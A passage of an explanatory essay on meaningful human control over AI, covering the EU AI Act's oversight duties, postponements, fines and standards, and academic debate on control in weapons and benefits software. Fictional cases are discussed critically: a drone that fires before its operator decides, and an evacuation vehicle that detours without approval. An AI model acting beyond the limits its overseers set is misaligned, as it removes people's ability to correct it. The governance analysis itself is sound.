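The staff who oversee the tool need "the necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority. Article 26 does not define these words, but authority and support seem the most demanding. A caseworker who has to justify every override to a manager with targets for speed has the button from paragraph (d) but arguably lacks the authority. If she has four minutes per application, she also lacks the support. However, Article 26 leaves the agency free to organize its own resources when it implements the oversight measures the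 company has identified.

Article 27 provides some of the evidence. It requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in the assessment how they will implement human oversight. The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on the market, but the oversight plan does not need the regulator's approval. The agency's other evidence would be training records, staff schedules, written instructions that give caseworkers the power to override the tool, and the tool's logs. A consultant writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly found gaps in this kind of evidence among organizations preparing for the Act. One cause was the belief that compliance is the vendor's job.

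The agency monitors the tool while it is in use. Suppose the tax authority changes a form in March, and the weekly chart shows scores for self-employed applicants dropping. If the drop points to a risk in the Act's sense, the agency must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the company and the regulator. The company then has to evaluate the new information in its risk file, repeating the process it began before the sale. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain the documents through the regulator when they need them for their own work.

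### Decisions that no person makes

None of these articles requires a person to decide each application. The Commission's examples of systems that are high-risk but not prohibited include one that checks an application for social benefits against external databases and then generates the decision itself. An agency could let such a tool decide 1,000 applications a day while one trained official watches the charts, rereads twenty files (2 percent) and can stop the tool at any time. It is hard to say whether that oversight is "commensurate" with the risk that an applicant can't pay rent, because Article 14 doesn't specify what share of decisions a person must review. It sets a number only for biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match.

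This arrangement corresponds to level 4 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. They would allow that level for weapons only by exception, whereas the AI Act routinely allows its civilian equivalent. The lower stakes explain much of this difference, since an agency can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay the arrears, although that may not undo the harm if the family has already lost its home.

Other laws may still require a person to be involved in decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) warn that a system's appearance among their examples does not make its use lawful, because it must also comply with other legislation. The important law here is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those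 decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorize exceptions with suitable safeguards, so whether a benefits agency must involve a person depends partly on its country. Any duty to involve a person in each decision is more likely to come from privacy law than from the AI Act.

### Fines

A company that neglects Article 14 also breaches Article 16, which makes it responsible for meeting all the design requirements. It can then be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its turnover, and the higher figure applies, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. A company with a turnover of €200 million therefore faces a ceiling of €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover is only €6 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The same ceilings apply to deployers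 that breach Article 26. Giving misleading information to the authorities can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, according to Eduverse.

The agency may never pay a fine, because each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities. In a country that exempts them, the regulator can still order the agency to correct the failure or stop using the tool. Fines therefore put more pressure on the software company than on the agency whose caseworkers oversee the tool.

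If the company also developed the general-purpose AI model on which it built the tool, its regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders. The public agency stays under its national regulator.

### Standards and guidance

What Article 14 requires depends on what "effectively" means, and companies will look to technical standards for a practical definition. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. In practice, the standards could affect the design of a caseworker's screen more than the wording of Article 14 does.

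The quality management standard is the furthest along. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication in July. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's commentary on an earlier draft, notes that the standard's legal effect depends on the citation. In May, the risk management standard was still only a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent to their national members for comment.

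The draft standard on human oversight came last, in August 2026. It treats the subject separately, although in December 2025 AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, still referred to a planned standard that combined it with logging and transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's catalog entry for the draft, lists a comment deadline of October 7 and a lowest price of €105.20. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains requirements and guidance, is not specific to any sector, and is intended mainly for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore help the software company more than the agency, which has to work out what "authority" and "support" mean for its staff.

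The Commission's guidance does not yet explain Article 14 either. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, after missing a February deadline. They cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, where an explanation of Article 14 would belong.

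### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities as the reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as the scoring tool, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

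The agency may have even longer. If the company first sells the tool before December 2, 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the company and the agency have until August 2, 2030 to comply. Later copies of the same model get the same grace period. The 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities, so a bank that keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring tool from before the cutoff has no deadline for making it comply.

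The Omnibus does not change the text of Article 14 or Article 26. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* tells clients that, apart from the dates, the substantive duties are unchanged. That is right for the benefits tool but less simple for products. A new provision lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for certain products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well. The Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 26. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

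The Omnibus also relaxed a more general duty that bears on oversight. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This will make little legal difference for the caseworkers who oversee the scoring tool once Article 26 applies, because that article requires the agency to choose people with the necessary competence and training. Until then, the agency has only the weaker duty.

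### South Korea and the United States

South Korea and the United States have similar rules, neither of which covers weapons. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that help public bodies decide who qualifies for services. It requires businesses to have a risk management plan, assign people to manage and supervise the system, and document what they did. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below the EU's maximum, and the government has said it will not impose any for at least the first year. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI, including testing, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, and human oversight suited to the use. The memorandum sets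 no fines, but an agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency's own chief AI officer grants a written waiver. This duty to stop makes the memorandum closer to a prohibition than Article 14 is.

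## The case that wider use improved the concept

The AI Act makes many people responsible for a system at many stages of its life. Some philosophers, engineers and military lawyers think human control should have worked this way from the start, for weapons as much as for benefits software. They agree with the campaign group Article 36 that pressing a button on cue is not real control, but they think focusing on the moment of attack makes it easy to miss the other stages at which people do have control.

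### Tracking and tracing

By 2018, diplomats had discussed meaningful human control for four years without settling what it meant. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are morally responsible for what they do. Under that theory, the process that leads someone to act must be able to respond to strong reasons for acting differently. An agoraphobic who knows he should help someone in the street but cannot leave the house does not meet this condition. The process must also be the person's own, which it is not if brainwashing produced it.

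Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two requirements into conditions for controlling it. The first is "tracking": the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Let P be the statement that a child is on the road. A self-driving car tracks P if both of these hold:

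- If P were true, the car would detect a child.
- If P were false, the car would not detect one.

The car must then do what the relevant people have reason to want, and its behavior must change if their reasons change. A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

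The other condition is "tracing". At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, or be in a position to, and must understand that others may hold her responsible for its effects. She does not have to be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

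To satisfy tracking, a self-driving car taking a woman home past a school must brake for a child, must not brake hard for a plastic bag when a truck is close behind, and must change course if she picks another destination. If she wants to break the speed limit, the car should keep to the limit, because the relevant reasons there are those of the public authority that made the traffic rules. None of this depends on whether she is holding a steering wheel. Planners can also improve tracking without changing the car. If it handles cyclists badly, for example, separate lanes would keep them out of its way.

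Holding the wheel might not help her much. At 50 kilometers per hour, the car covers about 14 meters every second. If she needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, it will have traveled more than 40 meters.

Tracing does not require anyone to steer either, but it does require one person who both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it. Suppose the engineers know that the car often misses cyclists at dusk, but assume that the passenger will watch for them. The passenger accepts responsibility for the car, but she believes the advertisements and thinks it can see everything. Tracing fails because neither the engineers nor the passenger meet both conditions. This failure is easy to overlook, but better training and a special license for passengers might solve the problem.

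The theory's standard for weapons is not especially lenient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a robot able to start attacks without supervision on a present-day battlefield would not be under meaningful human control. They also doubt that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to ensure control, because commanders may not understand an autonomous weapon well enough or may not feel responsible for what it does. But they reject the view that a person must always approve each attack shortly before it happens. A commander could control a future weapon from far away and long in advance if it responded to the right reasons and she understood it and accepted responsibility.

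They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon, because it does what she wants and she knows she is responsible. Campaigners may dislike this conclusion. Control makes the commander answerable but does not make the attack lawful, so the concept cannot replace the rules of distinction or proportionality.

### Four properties for a design team

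Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" without more specific instructions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a Delft group that includes van den Hoven, therefore derives four properties that a team can design for. One of its two examples is a hiring tool. Applicants record answers on video, and a program scores traits such as creativity from their faces, words and tone of voice. The developers trained it on interviews with current employees and on those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores.

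The team would first define where the system may operate. Car engineers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic for which they design the automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought and ought not to do, and call the result a *moral* operational design domain. For the hiring tool, the team would interview employers, who may want less discrimination and more applicants, and applicants, who may want a say in how they present themselves. The team would then build limits into the tool, much as aircraft makers install software to block commands that would take the plane outside its safe range. It might also conclude that nobody should use the tool.

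People and software also need compatible representations of the task. It is dangerous for a driver to believe the car is steering when its software leaves the steering to the driver. In hiring, a manager may think the "teamwork" score measures how well an applicant works with colleagues, when it actually measures how closely the applicant's manner resembles that of employees with good reviews. The team would have to agree with employers and applicants on what each trait means for the job, then check the scores against that meaning.

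The next property concerns the people in charge, and it can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and given authority only over what they are able to control. A hiring manager who approves every recommendation without assessing any candidates has the authority but lacks the ability. To fix this, the team would find out how many interviews she can properly review in a day and give her the information, time and training to disagree with a score.

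The last property is a link between what the system does and what people decided. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at the time that she is responsible for whom it excludes. Someone who later investigates a rejection should be able to find that decision. The team would therefore log important choices about the tool's design and use, and the reasons for them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient, and they do not say what degree of each is needed. Article 36's elements of control have the same weakness, so the advance is mainly practical. Engineers can record who set a pass mark and why, which gives them more to work with than a demand for "substantive" control.

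### Measuring whether a system tracks reasons

To test for tracking, someone must first decide whose reasons are relevant and how much each one counts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open because the answer differs between a car and a care robot. Two people can therefore agree about everything a car does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

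Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that even when people agree on the reasons, those reasons often fail to single out one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. Neither may be better, yet they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. Hiring is often like this. If one applicant has more experience and another learns faster, a tool that ranks them settles a choice that the employer's reasons left open, so it is unclear what it would mean for the ranking to track those reasons.

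Kozlovski finds that none of three existing proposals solves the problem. The first would have systems track only good reasons and ignore people's actual motives, but then a car might refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino, and good reasons themselves often leave a choice open. The second, the moral operational design domain, excludes some reasons from consideration but does not settle conflicts among the rest. The third ranks reasons by how immediate they are. For example, a car gives its driver the wheel because she wants it, then takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstacle, because her more distant aim of staying safe overrides her immediate wish. Such a ranking could settle every case only if someone could place all the reasons on a single numerical scale, and the choice between law and the clarinet suggests that this is often impossible.

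The objection limits what tracking can show, but many of the failures people worry about are not close calls. A tester could have actors of different ethnicities give identical answers in the same manner and see whether the hiring tool's scores change, since no relevant reason would justify a difference. For close calls, the tool could report that there is no clear winner and leave the choice to a manager. Tests of tracking are therefore better at showing that people lack control than at certifying that they have it.

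### Targeting as the work of many people

The theory allows control to be distant from the final act, and in military practice it often is. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) argues that meaningful human control is not the only or the best way to describe what people do in targeting. Ekelhof first set out this argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that drew on research with more than fifty practitioners.

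Her example is an F-16 pilot who has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before takeoff, he receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation of which weapons to use. He flies within range of the compound, the computer suggests when to release his GPS-guided bombs, and he presses the switch. He probably never sees the target, and he doesn't gather intelligence about it or analyze whether the attack is lawful. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that before he took off.

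Considered alone, the pilot seems uncomfortably close to the soldier who presses "fire" when a light comes on. Either ordinary bombing from a crewed aircraft lacks meaningful human control, or the control lies outside the cockpit. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across many people and stages. She still thinks the concept could help set a threshold for acceptable conduct if people apply it to the military organization and not just the operator.

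This is a good argument against anyone who looks only at the last person to touch the weapon, but Article 36's 2013 demand already covered the people who plan an attack as well as the operator. The F-16 case also differs from an autonomous weapon because somebody chose the compound, and the bombs fell on the coordinates they had selected. When the loitering munition circles over the road, nobody has chosen the vehicle it will strike. Ekelhof shows that many people can share control over one attack, but not that their combined work is enough when none of them has picked the target.

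In *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a fictional drone strike. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and it prompts its operator to approve a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because developers had set the boundaries of the drone's behavior and a campaign planner had authorized it to strike in remote areas.

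She divides a weapon's life into design, operational planning, and the tactical stage, when it engages a target. In her view, the most critical decision in operational planning is whether to use the weapon in a given environment. Design choices also affect what an operator can do later. An operator may respond differently to a screen that shows a 95 percent chance that the target is an enemy than to one that shows a 5 percent chance that it is not.

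Trabucco does not claim that control at all these stages amounts to meaningful control. Her scenario gives Article 36 some support, because a rule requiring a positive human action before each attack would have stopped the drone from firing. She correctly objects that such a rule removes the advantage of autonomy, but Article 36 would accept that loss.

Roff, who helped refine the concept of human control, accepts a broad view of it. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she describes it as all the structures through which people manage the conduct of war. She considers a weapon impermissible if it does not comply with the resulting rules, so a broad concept can still support a prohibition.

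### Control when nobody can intervene

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control and stop talking about a human "in the loop". In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he argues that people can define the loop however they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but is only supervising if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. The phrase also sets no standard for what the human does, so someone asleep at the controls still counts. He adds that it directs attention to the machine when the focus should be on people.

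It also leads people to blame whoever was nearest when something went wrong. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, who had lost track of which station was steering the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely.

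DiNapoli defines human control of a system as generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape its outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this trade-off to a father letting his own child run ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but holding the hand of a neighbor's child he has not taught.

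The wider concept covers software that only recommends targets. DiNapoli mentions Israel's Gospel system, which suggests targets to analysts, and American prototypes that generate coordinates and match targets to weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to the American prototypes because they are not weapons, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out such software. Because this software can influence who dies in many strikes, covering it is one of the best reasons to widen the concept.

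The disadvantage is that DiNapoli does not require anyone to be able to intervene. He thinks such a requirement is too narrow and conflicts with existing practice, since many states use defensive weapons that act too fast for a person to intervene. But he does not say how much testing can make up for a lack of supervision, so a government could claim that a well-tested weapon needs hardly any supervision. He notes that the ICRC doubts whether control during development and deployment can compensate for a lack of control when the weapon selects and attacks targets.

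Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command* and want to replace "control" with "command". Their model is mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that control through a constant radio link is fragile because an enemy can disrupt the link, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes autonomous machines useful.

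They illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to consult him if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour without his approval. The commander approves the decision once contact returns.

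Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success. That is easy to accept for an ambulance when the alternative is to leave a wounded man in the forest, but with a weapon, the commander's limits would stop applying just when nobody could enforce them.

The case also tests the philosophical theory. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio et al., 2022) explains that control depends less on a causal connection than on whether the system's behavior is aligned with its controllers' reasons and varies with them. It seems to follow that people could control a machine that nobody can stop, as long as it does what they have reason to want. This sounds wrong, since a passenger does not control a bus just because it happens to be going her way.

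Tracking can account for the bus example because it depends on what would happen if the passenger's reasons were different. If she changed her mind, the bus would continue on its route, so it does not track her reasons. The same test explains when a lack of intervention matters for weapons. A ship's gun that fires at missiles for five seconds leaves almost no time for the relevant reasons to change, while a munition that circles for two hours leaves plenty. If a school bus turns onto the road, the munition tracks the commander's reasons only if it can detect the bus or receive an order to stop.

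This reply does not fully resolve the difficulty. The evacuation vehicle may have tracked the commander's reasons, but he could not have corrected it if it had misjudged them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people be able to bring a system back within its moral limits when necessary. On this point, their design properties are stricter and safer than the theory they derived them from.

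### Harms that nobody proposes to ban

A prohibition works best on things people can do without, but employers, banks and welfare agencies will keep using software to sort applications, and hardly anyone proposes to ban all of it. The rule "no control, no attack" offers little to someone who cannot get a loan. A duty to test a system, monitor it and correct its errors, like the one in the AI Act, at least addresses that person's problem, though critics reply that such duties can make bad systems look respectable.

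A person who controls each decision can also miss the harm. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a fictional executive who rejects an applicant named April because an accredited hiring system recommended it. He does not know that the system is biased against Black women. Herbert was free to decide otherwise, so the rejection might well satisfy a rule requiring human control over each decision. But he cannot explain why the system recommended rejecting April, and he could not have discovered the bias from her file. To find it, someone would have to compare how the system treats many applicants or examine its training data. The wider concept is more demanding than the original here because it makes somebody responsible for checking the system before Herbert uses it.

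Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted their theory to apply outside war because transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Researchers have since applied the concept to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. The civilian version is now so familiar that *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) opens by crediting the two philosophers with introducing the concept, although it later mentions Article 36's 2013 report.

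Liu and Xu also show that a broad concept of human control can still be strict where the stakes are highest. They would let AI decide routine matters alone and propose decisions under human supervision where the risk is moderate. In high-risk operations, such as those involving surgical robots or autonomous weapons, people would make the final decision.

### Many meanings and different purposes

Because the concept covers so much, people can mean different things by it. In *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023), the philosopher Scott Robbins separates three questions. The first is who should have control, whether designers, operators, governments, or the people about whom the system makes decisions. The second is whether they control the training data, the inputs or the outputs. The third is whether the control itself must be meaningful, or whether people must keep control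 over the things that are meaningful in life. Two companies could both promise meaningful human control over a hiring tool when one means that a manager can overrule a score and the other means that engineers chose the training data. People can use Robbins's questions to find out which one a company is offering.

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people should say what they want control for before deciding how to arrange it. Common purposes are safety, responsibility and dignity. When the purpose is safety, the hope is that a person will stop a mistaken drone attack, as in Davidovic's example of a supposed combatant who turns out to be carrying a carpet. Whether having that person there helps is an empirical question, and better testing before deployment might prevent more deaths. When the purpose is responsibility, someone has to understand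 the system and accept that they are answerable for it, as tracing requires. That person could be an operator, an engineer or a planner.

The case for widening the concept is strong where the purpose is safety or responsibility, but it does not answer the campaigners' argument from dignity. If it is wrong for a machine to determine who dies, a person has to make that decision about the people under attack. Engineers who tested the weapon two years earlier cannot have made it, however careful they were, because they knew nothing about those people.

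## The case that wider use diluted the concept

The theories that widened the concept set demanding conditions for control at a distance. An agency that wants to buy a scoring tool has an incentive to claim control without meeting those conditions, and critics of mandatory human oversight think the law makes this easy. They argue that the law permits systems that should not be used at all, as long as a person oversees them. They also argue that regulators end up checking whether a procedure exists instead of whether anyone has control, and that the public assumes a system is safe because a person is involved.

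Most of these critics write about benefits offices, courts and police forces, and none sets out to defend Article 36's demand. Their complaints need some further argument before they support the claim that wider use diluted an idea from the weapons debate.

### From "not without" to "allowed, provided"

The permission argument is that human control began as a necessary condition and became a sufficient one. Under the rule "No attack without human control", an attack that meets the condition can still be unlawful for other reasons. But if the rule is "Agencies may use the system if a person oversees it", an agency only has to name an overseer to defeat objections made on other grounds.

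*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and related documents. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that a human decision-maker keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds the same two flaws in all three approaches. He reads the experiments as showing that people cannot reliably do what policymakers expect of them. Because policymakers assume otherwise, he argues, the policies lend legitimacy to algorithms that governments should improve or abandon.

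Green's best example is a 2016 case, State of Wisconsin v. Loomis, about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The state's supreme court worried about errors, bias and due process, but it let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of these concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this makes little sense, because if the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worry about due process remains.

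A case from Detroit shows why even good oversight may not be enough. Police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Suppose his detectives were excellent, rejecting nine out of ten wrong matches and accepting every right one. Of 100 matches, they would accept about 10 wrong ones and 4 right ones, so roughly 70 percent of the matches they accepted would still be wrong. Green would ban police facial recognition because he thinks no form of oversight could make it appropriate.

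Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all before it uses one in high-stakes decisions. He would prohibit some uses outright. For the rest, whether an algorithm is justified would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, public tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
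|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must first show by experiment that they can oversee it. He suggests starting with laypeople, who are cheaper to study, and then testing the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body then approves or rejects the agency's report. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

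Like Article 36's demand, this makes "no" the default answer. In the bottom left cell of the table, however, an algorithm may decide alone, and Green thinks that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision, which is when Article 36 wants people to control attacks. Much like the defenders of the wider concept, he would shift attention from that moment to the institution. His study therefore supports a stricter test of whether to use a system, but it offers little support for requiring people to control each decision.

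One objection is that without a duty of oversight, agencies would run the same systems unsupervised. Green partly agrees, since he rejects simply removing human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, points out that the EU privacy law's restriction on solely automated decisions largely excludes tools that only advise a caseworker, while Article 14 of the AI Act covers them and requires more than nominal human involvement. The Act therefore added duties where the older restriction did not reach, and left that restriction in force.

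The permission argument does not describe what the AI Act did to the law on tools like this one, but it is stronger as a claim about how officials reason. Green describes the Austrian employment service, which praises its algorithm's precision but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics object. This shows officials using oversight as a defense, but not that they would have given up the algorithm without that defense. Loomis comes closest to showing that, because the court's approval rested on the judges' discretion. The final AI Act includes a weak version of Green's report in the form of an impact assessment for public bodies, which nobody has to approve.

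### Checking the procedure instead of the control

Lawmakers have practical reasons to like human oversight. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, explains that courts and agencies already work through human decision-makers, so a human overseer fits their existing procedures. Digital records also make it easy to verify that somebody pressed a button or ticked a box. She warns that oversight can become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

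Koulu's main evidence is EU policy from before the AI Act. In 2020 the European Commission's white paper on AI listed points at which a person might step in: before a decision takes effect, afterward, or while the system is running. Koulu objects that policymakers did not specify how the person and the system must interact for anyone to be protected. In a companion article, she argues that the policy papers do not reflect earlier research on how badly people control automation.

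A log can show how often caseworkers override a tool without showing whether they were right to. In a hypothetical example, two benefits agencies each process 1,000 applications with the same scoring tool, which gets 40 wrong at each agency. Caseworkers at both agencies override 30 scores, so both logs show an override rate of 3 percent. At the first agency, every override corrects a wrong score, which leaves 10 errors. At the second, one override corrects a wrong score and 29 replace right scores with wrong ones, which leaves 68 errors. The second agency would have made only 40 errors if it had followed the tool every time, but an inspector who looked only at the logs couldn't tell which agency's overrides had helped.

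*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a paper from July 2026, makes a similar point about the AI Act's logging duty. It argues that a record can satisfy the letter of that duty and still fail to support oversight if nobody can tell from it what the entries mean and how they relate to the decision.

Koulu also worries that turning decision-makers into overseers may contribute to the loss of human discretion instead of limiting it. A caseworker who decides for herself can make allowance for unusual circumstances, and her written reasons can show an applicant that somebody listened. Once she oversees a tool, the people who designed it do much of the deciding. Koulu admits that courts and agencies already handle many routine cases with standard solutions and little discretion, so the loss matters most in exceptional cases.

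In defense of procedures, a regulator cannot inspect control directly. It can inspect screens, schedules, training records and test results, and some of these are evidence of quality. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- Causal power: she can make a difference to the system or its effects.
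- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved.

An inspector can check the first condition by trying the override button, the second by testing what caseworkers understand, and part of the third by looking at their workload. Intentions are harder to inspect, and paperwork can weaken them. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has to file a report after each override may leave an output alone because she doubts she could justify changing it. They read Article 14 as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, but do not say what that level is in a given context.

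Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, and borrows from democratic theory the idea of building distrust into institutions. He would have organizations justify their oversight, preferably with tests of how well it works, and publish the results. He would also rotate auditors, let groups make some decisions, keep any one oversight body from becoming too powerful, and let people appeal. Rotating auditors would not help with the scoring tool, because its maker needs no outside auditor. Publication would help more, because the 29 spoiled scores would be hard to hide if the second agency had to recheck a sample of its overrides and publish what it found.

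Laux, working from drafts of the AI Act, thought that reading a duty to test overseers' effectiveness into them would go too far. The final Act's testing duty covers oversight but sets no pass mark. Much therefore depends on whether the technical standards require companies to disclose how overseers perform, as Laux recommends.

The danger Koulu describes is real, but rechecking a sample is also a procedure, and her criticism applies to procedures that record only a person's presence. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator some basis for demanding better ones, and the standard may rise as systems change. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and argues that there are limits to overseeing them by reacting to what they do. If reacting is not effective enough, the provider would have to design the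 system so that people can do some of the overseeing in advance. No regulator can enforce that reading yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### A person who makes the system look safe

A company may also advertise an overseer who does very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, define the practice by analogy with greenwashing, as describing a system in the most flattering terms without disclosing its possible downsides. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase fits remotely operated machines, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can be part of that loop. A program that scores an application usually has no such return path. Calling its user "in the loop" doesn't tell anyone what she sees, when she can intervene or whether intervening makes a difference.

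One of Wilson and colleagues' examples is a 2023 white paper in which the British government contrasted chatbots, which it thought needed little oversight, with a healthcare system that recommends a course of action to a person. They think the mention of a person was meant to reassure. Another is the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal on compensation for harm that has since been withdrawn. Because it excluded systems in which a human played a role, it gave companies a reason to say that a human played a role in theirs. These examples show why companies would benefit from humanwashing, but Wilson and colleagues do not document a company that did it. Humanwashing would probably work, since Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop.

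*Humanwashing* proposes a modest remedy. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect she has, and what evidence there is of that effect. If she has no evident effect on decisions, they advise against using the phrase. They also plan to survey and observe people who do this work. They do not propose that regulators punish misleading claims.

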